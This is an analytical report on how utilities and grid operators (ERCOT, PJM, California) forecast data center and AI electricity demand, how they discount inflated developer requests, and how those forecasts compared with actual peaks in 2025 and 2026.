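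The move out of inefficient server rooms is also largely over. Companies' internal data centers accounted for more than 60 percent of servers' electricity use in 2014 but only about 10 percent in 2023. Few idle machines remain there to consolidate.

AI servers offer less room for virtualization. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models work at about 80 percent of capacity, which leaves little slack to remove. They assume that servers answering users' requests reach only about 20 percent by 2030. Unlike the waste that virtualization removed, much of this slack serves a purpose, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours and keep them ready to respond quickly. These rates come from conversations with industry experts rather than industry-wide measurements, and better scheduling might save more than the researchers expect.

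Each generation of chips performs more calculations per unit of energy, but Smith and colleagues find that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. In the 2010s, efficiency gains came from both ordinary chip improvements and a large, one-time removal of waste. Chip improvements alone have not been enough to keep electricity use flat.

### Koomey's advice and the reply

Koomey has warned against exaggerated forecasts since the dispute with Mills. *New report out today* (Koomey 2026) summarizes a March 2026 guide for regulators written with GridLab. The guide advises regulators to examine what any forecast of explosive growth assumes about how much computing people will use and how efficiently data centers will supply it. It also advises them to ask whether developers have filed duplicate requests for power, and to analyze "amazing factoids" independently before repeating them.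 The guide points out that data centers used only about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that people have overestimated the energy use of information technology for decades.

Koomey also argues that rapid growth in electricity demand is local. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) compares demand at four Ohio utilities since 2019 and finds significant growth at only one, AEP Ohio. In an earlier report, excerpted by REGlobal, Koomey and others wrote that national data showed "no evidence for explosive demand growth in recent years", although demand had grown in some states.

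One objection to the warning in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) is that it came just as growth resumed. By the time the report was published in February 2025, data centers' electricity use had roughly tripled in a decade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in June 2026 that national electricity use had risen by more than 4 percent since November 2022, more than in the previous 15 years.

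Koomey is right that growth in national electricity use is not explosive, at a little over 1 percent a year. But the national total is a poor guide to data centers, whose share of US electricity rose from about 2 percent in 2020 to 4.4 percent in 2023 by Koomey's own figures. Even at 20 percent a year, their use would double in less than four years, so the small base is little comfort.

The long history of exaggeration is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mills's estimate was wrong because it relied on careless assumptions about equipment, and checking them exposed the error within months. But Koomey helped write both the 2007 report, whose projection was too high, and the 2016 report, whose projection was too low, and each relied on careful counts of equipment. A regulator who had learned from 1999 and 2007 to lower every forecast would have made the 2016 one less accurate. The record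 supports checking a forecast's assumptions more than it supports expecting the forecast to be too high.

Large technology companies and electricity users both have an interest in the argument. NVIDIA, which sells most of the GPUs used for AI, paid for the Bipartisan Policy Center report and might benefit if people worried less about AI's demand for power. Manufacturers want to avoid paying for power plants and lines that data centers turn out not to need. After Koomey's talk in August 2026, the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association told utilities to "prove the demand first", according to the association's *Koomey Tests Forecasts, OMA Puts Regulators on Watch* (2026). These interests are a reason to apply the same checks to low forecasts as to high ones, though they don't make Koomey's figures wrong.

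Such checks rely on what companies have already ordered. Shehabi thinks forecasts for the next three or four years can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but calls anything further out "anyone's guess". Utilities have to commit to many power plants and transmission lines before that evidence exists.

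## Why do data center requests exceed the load that arrives, and how are they discounted?

Chip orders and construction sites help predict demand only a few years ahead, so utilities forecast data center load largely from developers' requests for power. Those requests total far more than the data centers are likely to use. In Georgia and Texas, they come to several times the local system's record load. Grid operators therefore count only a fraction of what developers request. The Texas grid operator found that about half of the projects without a contract connected, and that data centers drew about half the power they had requested. But these figures come from a few years of past projects and may not fit the much larger sites that developers now propose.

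### Five reasons requests are too high

The first reason is duplication. A developer who wants to build one data center may ask several utilities for power and keep the best offer. If five utilities each receive a request for the same 500 MW project, their lists total 2,500 MW, but no more than 500 MW can arrive. A utility can't find the duplicates by checking its own list, because each request comes from a real company with a plausible plan. According to the Rocky Mountain Institute's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, developers generally don't disclose their alternative sites. An opinion article in the trade publication RTO Insider quotes an estimate from a former senior director at Google that there could be "five to 10 times more interconnection requests than data centers actually being built".

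Other requests are speculative, from developers who have not committed any money. As of May 2026, the large loads on Georgia Power's list could add more than 68 GW by 2032, roughly four times the highest demand the utility has ever served. More than 60 GW of that was still in an early technical review, with no binding contract or financial commitment. If everything on the list were built, the company would have to connect more than 11 GW of large projects a year, compared with about 100 MW a year before 2021.

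Construction also runs late. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) puts the average delay at 180 days for large projects scheduled to enter service from 2022 to 2024. RMI gives a figure of about 220 days. If a data center that takes three years to reach full load opens half a year late, it will be about a sixth of its full load behind schedule for most of that time. The shortfall disappears once the site reaches full load, so delays distort forecasts for the next few years more than forecasts for 2040. Delays may be getting longer. RMI cites a JP Morgan analysis from May 2026 which found that more than 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for completion in 2027 was not yet under construction.

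Even a finished data center rarely draws all the power its developer requested, because the request covers a full building with every machine running at high load on a hot day. ERCOT compared requests with actual peaks at individual sites. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026), which explains the state's official demand forecast, relies on the experience of Silicon Valley Power, a city utility that has long served data centers. Mooney's presentation *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) contains PJM's rules.

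| Forecaster | Peak load as a share of the request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 49.8% | Average for data centers due in service in 2022–2024 |
| California | 67% | Upper end of the range at Silicon Valley Power's existing data centers |
| PJM | 70% | Default, unless a utility has data to support another figure |

ERCOT's figure is probably too low for the long run. Some of the sites were due to open as late as 2024, so they had little time to fill up with servers before ERCOT published its forecast in April 2025. ERCOT also used the utilities' schedules for how fast each site would grow, so it may have discounted the same slow start twice.

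The last source of excess is the load factor, which affects energy more than peak demand. A data center with a peak of 1,000 MW would use 8.8 TWh a year if it always ran at that peak. In California's meter data, existing data centers averaged 85 to 90 percent of their own annual maximum. At that load factor, the same data center would use 7.4 to 7.9 TWh.

PJM's 2026 forecast of energy use may be somewhat high for this reason. In the forecast, average load grows by about 66 GW, as much as the summer peak. If all of the growth came from data centers with California's load factors, average load would grow by only about 56 to 59 GW. This comparison is only suggestive, because electric heating and overnight car charging also add energy without raising the summer peak.

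Assuming a flat load profile can also overstate the peak. About 3,700 MW of large loads in Texas respond quickly to prices. ERCOT assumes that on summer days these customers cut back to 50 percent of full power when load is highest and to 15 percent when load minus wind and solar output is highest. On that assumption, counting them at full power would overstate the summer peak by about 1,850 MW.

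The first four errors multiply. Suppose a developer files a 1,000 MW project with two utilities, the project has an even chance of going ahead, and the finished data center would draw 67 percent of the power requested. The two utilities together list 2,000 MW. The expected load is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.67 = 335 MW, about a sixth of the listed total, without accounting for any delay.

### What happened when Ohio required money

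Charging for requests is a simple way to find out how serious they are. In 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a tariff, a set of rates and conditions, for data centers served by AEP Ohio. Developers have to show that they can pay. They also owe nonrefundable study fees, and exit fees if they fail to meet their contracts. Before the tariff, developers had requested 30 GW, nearly three times AEP Ohio's typical peak of 10.5 GW. Under the tariff they signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, according to RMI, or 19 percent of the earlier requests.

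The 19 percent counts signed contracts, not load that has arrived, so it is not a realization rate. It does show that developers would not back most of their requests with money on those terms. Some of the other 81 percent may have been real projects that developers took to utilities with easier terms, in which case that load will appear elsewhere. Some of the 5.6 GW may also never arrive, because developers can still pay the exit fee and abandon a project.

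AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030 fell by about a third, much less than its list of requests did. One reason is that the utility already had 12.2 GW under contract before the tariff. RMI puts the reduced forecast at 7.6 GW, which must count only new load because the utility's existing peak is higher than that. At Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company, the 2030 forecast fell by about half, to 3.2 GW, after a 2025 settlement required long-term financial commitments and the state commission's approval for any cut in contracted capacity. Even without the speculative requests, new projects would add 73 percent to AEP Ohio's historic peak and 66 percent to Indiana Michigan's.

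### ERCOT's measured discounts

Texas has gone further than other regions in measuring how much of the requested load arrives. For its 2025 forecast, ERCOT asked utilities to list large projects as either "contracts" or "officer letters." Contracts were projects with a signed agreement and a financial commitment. Officer letters were projects without an agreement that a utility officer had vouched for in a letter to ERCOT.

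ERCOT published one forecast with these loads as the utilities had submitted them and another with three adjustments. It delayed every project by 180 days. It cut data centers, other than cryptocurrency mines, to 49.8 percent of their requests. Then it cut officer-letter projects to 55.4 percent, because that was the share of such projects due in 2024 that had connected. For every 100 MW requested, the adjusted forecast therefore counted:

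| | Contract | Officer letter |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 49.8 MW | 27.6 MW |
| Other large load | 100 MW | 55.4 MW |

RMI calculates that ERCOT's adjusted forecast for 2030 included only 37 percent of the requested load. ERCOT still expected energy use to grow by 13.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2031, compared with 3.1 percent a year in the previous decade.

The adjustment could still overstate load, because ERCOT assumed that every project with a contract would eventually connect. The figure for officer letters is also based on a single year, and it measures the share of projects, not of megawatts.

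### Texas forecasts 368 GW

A year later, on April 15, 2026, ERCOT filed a much larger preliminary forecast, with peak demand of 367,790 MW in 2032. That is more than four times its record of 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. ERCOT (2026) described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built". Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said ERCOT believed the figure to be "higher than expected future load growth".

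A change in the rules led ERCOT to publish a forecast it did not believe. Under new requirements from the state legislature and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ERCOT added the loads that utilities had reported under set criteria to its own economic forecast, and then had to ask the commission to approve any adjustment. The preliminary figure did not include the 2025 discounts. ERCOT (2026) later acknowledged in its monthly newsletter that few people in the industry found the figure credible for planning.

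The same forecast was just as hard to believe for nearer years. It put the 2029 peak at 278,003 MW, so demand would have to more than triple in about three years. The actual peak in May 2026 was 77,822 MW, slightly below the May 2025 peak, though a single month's peak depends heavily on the weather.

The 2025 discounts would have greatly reduced the 2032 forecast, which is about 282 GW above the record peak. If all of that excess came from data centers with contracts, cutting it to 49.8 percent would leave a total of about 226 GW. If it all came from data centers with officer letters, the total would be about 163 GW. These figures are rough because the excess also included other kinds of load, but even the lower one is nearly twice the record peak.

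### What the Texas commission chose

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to correct the forecast. The first was a new historical realization rate. ERCOT would count how many of the computing loads that utilities reported in 2025 and expected to connect by March 1, 2026, had connected by that date.

This is a direct measurement, but it could be too high or too low for 2032. Projects due within a year or so were probably well advanced when the utilities reported them, so they should succeed more often than projects due in six years. But a project that opened in April 2026 would count as a failure even though it was only a month late.

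The second option, which ERCOT recommended, relied on a new process called Batch Zero. ERCOT previously studied large projects one at a time. In Batch Zero, it studies projects of 75 MW or more together and sorts their requests into three groups. Base Load consists of mature projects that ERCOT has already fully studied, and they receive all the power they requested. Studied Load consists of projects for which ERCOT must still determine how much power the grid can supply. Excluded Load consists of projects that have not advanced far enough and must wait for a later batch. Developers had requested more than 450 GW, and ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as Base or Studied Load.

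On June 18 the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to base the adjusted forecast on the Base Load figure. Commissioners said this would base planning on actual numbers, and that the industry had already examined the Batch Zero rules closely. ERCOT had also argued that Batch Zero would lead to a transmission plan companies could build, and that a statistical discount would not.

The choice delayed the forecast. ERCOT had to classify the projects by August 7 and expected to have the adjusted total in mid-August. Meanwhile, the commission excused it from publishing its May report on generating capacity and its 2026 regional transmission plan. As a rough estimate of the adjusted total, adding the batch's 100 GW to the 2023 record gives about 186 GW, half of the preliminary figure. Counting only Base Load would give a lower total, although ordinary growth would add some back.

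Batch Zero measures how far a project has advanced, not how much power it will draw. If ERCOT counts Base Load at its full allocation, and data centers again draw only half of their requests, the forecast for the next few years will still be too high. The forecast for 2032 could be too low, because some of the excluded projects will be ready by then and some developers have not filed yet. ERCOT could have avoided the first problem by combining the two options, using Batch Zero to decide which projects to count and past measurements to decide how much of each project's request to count.

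### How PJM vets requests

PJM has less direct information than ERCOT. It has no queue for large loads, so it relies on utilities to submit their requests each year, as PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) explains. It asks for them in July, receives them in September and publishes the forecast in January. The large load adjustment is the total of PJM's changes for large loads.

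For the January 2026 forecast, PJM let only firm projects, those with a signed commitment, affect the capacity auctions. It assumed that data centers would take at least 36 months to reach full load and would draw 70 percent of the requested capacity, unless the utility could show otherwise. It generally counted non-firm projects as zero before 2030 and cut them by half from 2030 on, then reduced many of them further to fit national projections.

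A firm request for 1,000 MW would therefore add 700 MW to the forecast once the data center was full. A non-firm request of the same size would add nothing in 2029 and at most 350 MW later. Mooney does not give a measured completion rate to support the 50 percent cut, though 50 percent is close to the 55.4 percent ERCOT found for officer letters.

PJM checked utilities' requests against national projections to catch duplicates and speculation that no utility could see on its own. It estimated that it had about 40 percent of the country's data centers in 2025. After reviewing public projections from several consultancies and other sources, it concluded that data center load in its territory could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. According to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, utilities had asked for about twice that. The check depends on the accuracy of the projections,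 and it is partly circular if they were based on utility forecasts.

PJM also made exceptions for AEP. It did not halve AEP's non-firm total, because it found that AEP had already cut its requests by more than half. It accepted a higher share of power drawn after seeing the company's data.

Utilities defined firm projects differently. PPL's had a signed service agreement, while FirstEnergy's had a contract or were under construction. PJM counted every project submitted by Exelon's utilities as firm because the customer had made a commitment and paid a deposit. PJM's January forecast raised the 2031 summer peak for Commonwealth Edison, Exelon's utility in northern Illinois, by 3.7 GW, as Utility Dive reported. Six months later, Exelon cut its own estimate of "high probability" projects by 7 GW. The forecast and the estimate may not cover the same projects, but a deposit evidently did not guarantee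 that a project would go ahead.

The stricter rules helped lower PJM's near-term forecast, but the effect faded in later forecast years. PJM cut its forecast of the 2031 summer peak by 1,630 MW, well under half of its cut for 2028, and after 2032 the new forecast was higher than the old one. Part of the reason is that the rules allow non-firm projects only from 2030. The forecast of 222 GW for 2036 therefore depends partly on requests without contracts, which are the least reliable kind.

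The changes also varied by area. PJM cut its 2031 peak forecast for AEP's territory by 3.7 GW and raised Commonwealth Edison's by the same amount. The AEP cut is consistent with the new tariffs in Ohio and Indiana. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies read PJM's near-term cuts as delays rather than weaker demand, which would mean that much of the missing load will still arrive later.

### Charles River's outside forecast

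In January 2026 PJM's board asked for four further improvements: state review of large loads, a way to deal with duplicate requests, more outside review and more openness (Bobbio 2026, *Third Party Review of Large Load Adjustments*). PJM hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to examine the utilities' submissions and make its own forecast of data center load.

Charles River's forecast covers every hour from 2027 to 2047. *Charles River Associates Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology* (Stover and Patria, 2026) outlines two approaches. The top-down approach starts with unconstrained demand for data centers, then reduces it for practical limits such as shortages of chips, cables, labor, generation and transmission. The bottom-up approach produces a separate estimate, and the consultants reconcile the two. They also allow for data centers with their own power plants and produce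 several scenarios. This method should handle duplicates better than a list of requests does, because a developer who files five requests for one data center still needs only one set of chips.

Charles River has a business interest in demand forecasts, though. Charles River Associates (2026) disclosed that it works for many utility and data center clients, and said it keeps its project teams separate to protect their independence. It also advised PJM on the backstop capacity purchase, whose size depends on the forecast, according to PJM (2026).

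PJM also tightened its process for the 2027 forecast. Utilities now have to ask customers whether they have filed duplicate requests elsewhere, and give state regulators a chance to comment. They also fill in a standard template that includes the status of each contract. In July the board decided to set up a registry of large loads, and distribution utilities will have to supply information for it, according to PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). Asking customers about duplicates is an improvement, but developers have little reason to disclose that a project may go elsewhere.

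Twelve utilities presented their requests on September 29, and Charles River presented its results on November 2. PJM had said it would explain in November how it would use this information. On November 19, it posted materials for a November 24 meeting on its *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page. They included another Charles River presentation but not PJM's own adjustments. PJM's schedule, set out in *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline* (Mooney, 2026), allowed until December for the final adjustments, with the forecast due in January 2027.

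PJM may eventually get a queue. In November it proposed to federal regulators that it study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### Utilities lower their forecasts

The utilities' new submissions were lower than their old ones. Jefferies analysts estimated that this might shrink PJM's planned backstop purchase from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

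That would cut the purchase by 91 percent, although utilities may have withdrawn a much smaller share of their data centers. The shortfall is the difference between required and available capacity, which are both large, so a small percentage change in either can remove most of it. With PJM's reserve margin of about 20 percent, a drop in load of about 5,100 MW, or about 3 percent of the peak PJM had forecast for 2028, would reduce the purchase by 6,170 MW. An error of 3 percent is ordinary in a two-year forecast, but here it could decide whether PJM buys the output of several large power plants.

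Money may again have played a part. Under PJM's original plan, utilities would have paid for some of the capacity in proportion to the load growth they forecast. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* anticipated that load forecasts might become more conservative once they carried real costs. The Ohio tariff had a similar effect on developers. But the utilities also had to answer PJM's new questions and had another year of news about delayed projects, so cost may not have been the main reason.

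If cost was the reason for the lower forecasts, they are not necessarily more accurate. A utility has a reason to forecast high if it earns a return on new lines, and a reason to forecast low if it must pay for capacity in proportion to its forecast. PJM later revised the plan, and the consultancy ICF said the revision reduces the risk to utilities, which may also weaken their reason to forecast low.

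### California's arithmetic

California publishes enough detail to check its calculation. In December 2025, seven utilities reported requests totaling 23,278 MW. The state's energy commission counts 67 percent of each request as the power the finished data center would draw, then multiplies by the probability that projects at the same stage will be built. It uses one set of probabilities for the planning forecast, which guides statewide decisions about power supply. It uses higher ones for a local forecast, which guides the size of local wires, where too little capacity would be harder to fix.

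| Stage | Requested (MW) | Probability, planning | Expected load (MW) | Probability, local | Expected load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 4,442 | 70% | 2,083 | 100% | 2,976 |
| Active application | 9,391 | 33% | 2,076 | 50% | 3,146 |
| Inquiry | 8,406 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 563 |
| Silicon Valley Power, all stages | 1,038 | 100% | 695 | 100% | 695 |
| Total (before rounding) | 23,278 | | 4,855 | | 7,381 |

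The totals match the growth that the commission forecasts by 2040 and come to 21 and 32 percent of the requests. Silicon Valley Power has its own row because so many companies want to build in its territory that a new project soon replaces any that drops out. The commission expects the total to arrive, although individual projects may well fail.

Publishing two forecasts is a sensible way to handle caution, because local planners get a higher number for a stated reason and the planning forecast remains a best estimate. Both forecasts are weak at long horizons because they include only projects that developers have already proposed. Growth therefore levels off after the mid-2030s, when most of those projects would be finished.

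Timing adds one more factor:

expected load in a given year = requested power × probability × share drawn × share of the ramp completed

Suppose a utility has 10,000 MW of data center requests and is forecasting demand for summer 2032. It uses California's planning probabilities and assumes that each data center reaches full load in equal steps over five years. Signed projects open in summer 2028, and projects with active applications open in summer 2030.

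| Stage | Requested (MW) | Probability | Share drawn | Ramp completed | Load in 2032 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agreement | 1,000 | 70% | 67% | 80% | 375 |
| Active application | 3,000 | 33% | 67% | 40% | 265 |
| Inquiry | 6,000 | 0% | | | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | | | 640 |

The forecast for 2032 is 640 MW, about 6 percent of the requests. Once every site is full, the same projects would draw 1,132 MW. If all of them opened a year late, the 2032 load would fall 35 percent to 414 MW, but the eventual load would not change. Raising the probability for applications from 33 to 50 percent would increase the 2032 figure to about 777 MW. In the middle of a building boom, a one-year error in the opening dates can therefore change a given year's forecast more than a large error in the probabilities.

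### Why past rates may not carry over

All of these methods apply rates from past projects to new ones. Wilson and Meyer (2025) point out in *Forecasting for Large Loads* that forecasters lack historical data on many of the new kinds of facility and that the technology is changing quickly. New projects may also differ in size from past ones. ERCOT appears to have taken a simple average of the percentage of requested power that each site drew, so a small data center counted as much as a huge one. Suppose nine sites that each requested 50 MW draw 45 percent, and one that requested 1,000 MW draws 80 percent. The simple average is 48.5 percent, but together the ten sites draw 69 percent of the power they requested. If today's requests come mostly from sites like the tenth, a forecast based on the simple average would be far too low.

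Larger AI sites could well use a larger share of the power they request, if the servers that train AI models are as busy as Berkeley Lab's researchers assume. The California commission warns that its 67 percent figure reflects existing data centers and that AI facilities may behave differently. But very large projects may be less likely to be finished, or may take longer, because they need more equipment and often new transmission lines. Forecasters don't yet have enough completed projects to say which effect is stronger.

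Large projects also make the total harder to predict, even if the average completion rate is right. If 20 independent projects of 50 MW each have a 50 percent chance of being built, the expected total is 500 MW with a standard deviation of about 112 MW. If a single 1,000 MW project has the same chance, the expected total is the same, but the result will be either 0 or 1,000 MW. Large projects are also not independent, because they rely on the same few chip suppliers, the same investors and the same demand for AI. A change in any of these could delay or cancel many projects together, and adding more projects to the list does little to reduce that risk.

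Under PJM's preliminary forecast, much of the growth in data center load would come in places where utilities have little experience of how data center projects turn out. In 2025, a single utility's territory had 67 percent of PJM's data center load. In 2030, the largest share in any territory would be only 36 percent.

Deposits and discounts also change what developers request. If a utility starts to require deposits, the weakest projects leave, and the rest should be completed more often than earlier projects were. Applying the old completion rate to the new list would then discount the same speculation twice. PJM avoided this mistake when it left AEP's reduced total alone. Where requests are still free, discounting can inflate them, because a developer who knows that the grid operator will count only half of a request has a reason to ask for twice as much.

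ERCOT said in 2025 that it would update its rates as more projects connected. That would help with all of these problems if ERCOT also reported the results by size and type of project. Until the first very large AI sites have run for a few years, planners are safer using a range of rates than a single one. Published estimates of the share of its requested load that a data center draws already range from about 50 to 70 percent, so this assumption alone can change the forecast by 40 percent.

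## Have forecasts of AI electricity demand been too high so far?

Short-range forecasts have not been too high so far. Large loads in PJM's territory, most of them data centers, drew more power in July 2025 than PJM had forecast six months earlier. Forecasts for 2030 are harder to judge. The utilities' combined forecast looks too high compared with most independent estimates of how many data centers companies can build and equip. But one of those estimates dates from 2024, and at least one forecaster has raised its range sharply since then.

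### PJM's forecast for July 2025

In its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report*, PJM (2026) compared the large loads in its January 2025 forecast with the loads that utilities later reported for July 2025. PJM plans to publish such a report every May, according to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026).

| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Reported (MW) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | −10.7% |
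| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | +2.0% |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 | 623 | −12.4% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas | 289 | 255 | +13.3% |
| These four zones | 7,566 | 8,167 | −7.4% |
| Four other zones | 169 | not available | |
| All zones | 7,735 | 8,167 | −5.3% |

The last row understates how far the forecast fell short, because it compares a forecast for eight zones with load from only four. Three of the other zones have no historical data, and PJM withheld the figure for Baltimore because it would reveal a single customer's load. In the four zones with both figures, the forecast was 7.4 percent too low. Dominion, which serves the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, accounts for 593 MW of the 601 MW shortfall. Boyd notes that PJM's forecasts may include other kinds of large load, so the forecast for data centers alone may have been even lower.

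Critics had expected PJM's forecasts to be too high. Kelly-Detwiler (2025) argued in an opinion column, *Insufficient Data Center Load Forecasting Likely a Big Part of PJM's Problem*, that PJM had barely reduced the numbers it received from utilities, and that inflated forecasts had probably cost consumers billions of dollars in capacity auctions. The July 2025 figures don't settle that argument, because PJM held the auction for that summer in 2024, using an older forecast, and Kelly-Detwiler expected the largest errors in later years.

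The test also covers only a few months. A large data center takes years to fill, so most of the 8,167 MW was probably already running when PJM made its forecast. A forecast that is nearly right early on can still be far off years later. The utilities' 1977 forecast was roughly 35 percent too high after ten years, but at the same growth rates it would have been only 3 percent too high after one.

Sussler (2026), in *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*, asked on behalf of Maryland's utility customers whether all the utilities metered the reported loads in the same way, whether those loads peaked at the same time as PJM's whole system, and whether the metered customers were the ones in the forecast. Without those answers, nobody outside PJM can tell whether Dominion's extra load came from new sites that opened early or from existing sites that drew more power than expected.

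Hot weather could explain part of the gap, because it makes cooling systems work harder. Cooling and other overhead make up about 31 percent of the load at US data centers on average, according to Berkeley Lab. At that share, overhead would have had to run about a quarter above PJM's expectation to account for the whole 601 MW, which is a lot for weather alone.

PJM's report also charts earlier forecasts, back to 2022, but they don't all measure the same thing. According to a note on the New Jersey utility, PJM lacked hourly records of existing data centers in 2024, so its forecast showed only additional load, and the chart adds an estimate of the existing load. Comparing the 2024 forecast with actual load would therefore partly test that estimate. The May 2027 report should allow a better test, because by then the January 2025 forecast can be compared with load 18 months later.

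National filings give a slightly longer horizon. Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies found that in 2022 utilities and grid operators expected the national summer peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025. Forecasts filed in 2025 put the same growth at 25 GW, so the 2022 forecasts seem to have underestimated three years of growth by more than a quarter. Wilson and colleagues describe the 25 GW as "actual" growth, but it is not based on metered demand.

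### Record peaks in PJM

PJM's 2025 forecast of total load was nearly exact. The forecast summer peak was 154.0 GW, according to PJM's (2026) presentation to Pennsylvania regulators. A June heat wave pushed the actual peak to 160.6 GW, but PJM's *Summer 2025 Weather Normalized RTO Coincident Peaks* (2025) puts the peak in typical weather at 153.9 GW. The large loads made up only about 5 percent of that total, so even an error of several percent in forecasting them had little effect on the accuracy of the total forecast.

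The summer of 2026 was much hotter. On July 2, PJM's load reached 168,158 MW and broke the 2006 record, according to preliminary figures in Dajewski (2026), *June Hot Weather Operations*. This unrestricted peak adds back power that customers stopped using at PJM's request. PJM called for reductions of about 6,113 MW that day. The forecast for a typical summer was 156,400 MW, 7 percent lower.

Most of that gap came from the weather. The load-weighted average temperature across PJM hit a record 97 degrees Fahrenheit. PJM's separate forecast for the kind of summer it expects one year in ten was 169.1 GW, and the peak came within 1 GW of it (Hanson 2026, *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*).

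Dajewski's figures allow a rough check on load growth. June 23, 2025, and July 1, 2026, were both weekdays with an average temperature of 95 degrees and the same score on PJM's index of heat and humidity. PJM's load peaked at 160.2 GW on the first day and 161.6 GW on the second, a rise of 0.9 percent. PJM had forecast about 1.5 percent growth between the two summers. One pair of days is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that load grew faster than PJM expected.

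### Texas grows fast, but not fast enough for its forecasts

Texas also set a demand record of 91,134 MW on July 22, 2026, 9,400 MW above the July 2025 peak (ERCOT, 2026). ENGIE's *ERCOT Forecasts Potential Record Summer Demand* (2026) reported that ERCOT had projected summer demand could reach about 92,211 MW, so its short-range figure was about 1 percent too high.

Comparing ERCOT's new peak load with the 2025 peak makes growth look faster than it was. The previous record, 85,508 MW, was set in the hot summer of 2023. Mey (2026), in *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*, puts the rise since then at 6 percent, or roughly 2 percent a year.

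Weather explains only part of the new record. S&P Global (2026) reported an average temperature of 91.5 degrees on July 22, well above normal for the date but below the record of 93.8 degrees in July 2022. Demand also stayed high for weeks. Mey (2026), in *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high*, reported that average load in the week ending August 22 was 10 percent above the highest week of summer 2025. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, found that Texans used 5.4 percent more electricity in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier.

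ERCOT's adjusted 2025 forecast had energy use growing by 13.6 percent a year through 2031. If energy use grows by 5.4 percent in 2026, which is rapid by any recent standard, it would then have to grow by about 15 percent a year for five years to reach the level forecast for 2031.

Peak forecasts require a similar acceleration. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) cites the consultancy's own forecast of 120 GW in 2030. DiGangi (2026), in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs*, gives ERCOT's long-term forecast as 154 GW by 2035, less than half of the preliminary April figure for 2032. Starting from the 2026 record, the peak would have to grow at these rates:

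| Forecast | Peak | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend Analytics, for 2030 | 120 GW | 7% |
| ERCOT as filed in 2025, for 2030 | 139 GW | 11% |
| ERCOT as reported by DiGangi, for 2035 | 154 GW | 6% |
| ERCOT preliminary 2026 forecast, for 2032 | 368 GW | 26% |

Even the lowest rate in the table is about three times the growth since 2023. Growth could still jump that much if many large data centers open at around the same time. But even a correct forecast of what customers want can overstate what the grid will serve. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reports that Ascend expects more than 80 percent of the large loads seeking connections in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030. Politics may also slow data centers. By September, Governor Greg Abbott had declared a moratorium on new data center connections, and ERCOT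 was auditing developers' proposals.

Electricity demand has grown more slowly nationally than in Texas. The country's highest simultaneous peak was 759 GW in July 2025, 1.9 percent above the 2024 record, according to OK Energy Today's *Nation’s electricity peak demand set records twice in July* (2025). At the time, EIA forecast that electricity demand would grow by just over 2 percent in both 2025 and 2026. The utilities and grid operators expected energy use to grow by 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. If it grows by about 2 percent in 2026, it would have to grow by an average of 6.6 percent a year over the following four years to reach the total they expected for 2030.

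### What chip supply allows

Forecasters can check these totals without relying on developers' requests, because an AI data center needs chips as well as a grid connection. The number of chips that manufacturers ship puts a ceiling on the load that AI can add:

added load = chips installed × watts per chip × server overhead × PUE × US share × share of full power drawn

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that work alongside the AI chips. PUE adds cooling and other building loads. The last factor accounts for chips that are idle or partly busy when the grid reaches its peak. The next table works through one year of shipments using illustrative round numbers.

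| Factor | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed worldwide | 10 million | |
| Maximum power per chip | 1,000 watts | 10.0 GW |
| Server overhead | adds 40% | 14.0 GW |
| PUE | 1.15 | 16.1 GW |
| US share | 50% | 8.1 GW |
| Share of full power drawn at the peak | 75% | 6.0 GW |

One year of shipments would therefore add at most 6 GW to US peak demand. Actual growth would be lower, because some new chips replace old ones and others sit in storage until a building or grid connection is ready.

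The calculation is most useful in reverse. A planner can take a load forecast and work out how quickly shipments would have to grow to make it possible. Starting with 6 GW in the first year, five years of shipments would add:

| Yearly growth in shipments | Load added over five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 GW |
| 20% | 45 GW |
| 39% | 65 GW |
| 57% | 90 GW |

The planner can then ask whether chip factories could expand that fast. The chips' total wattage matters more than their number, because fewer chips can produce the same load if each new chip draws more power. The US share is a particularly weak assumption, and raising it from 50 to 60 percent increases every figure in the table by a fifth.

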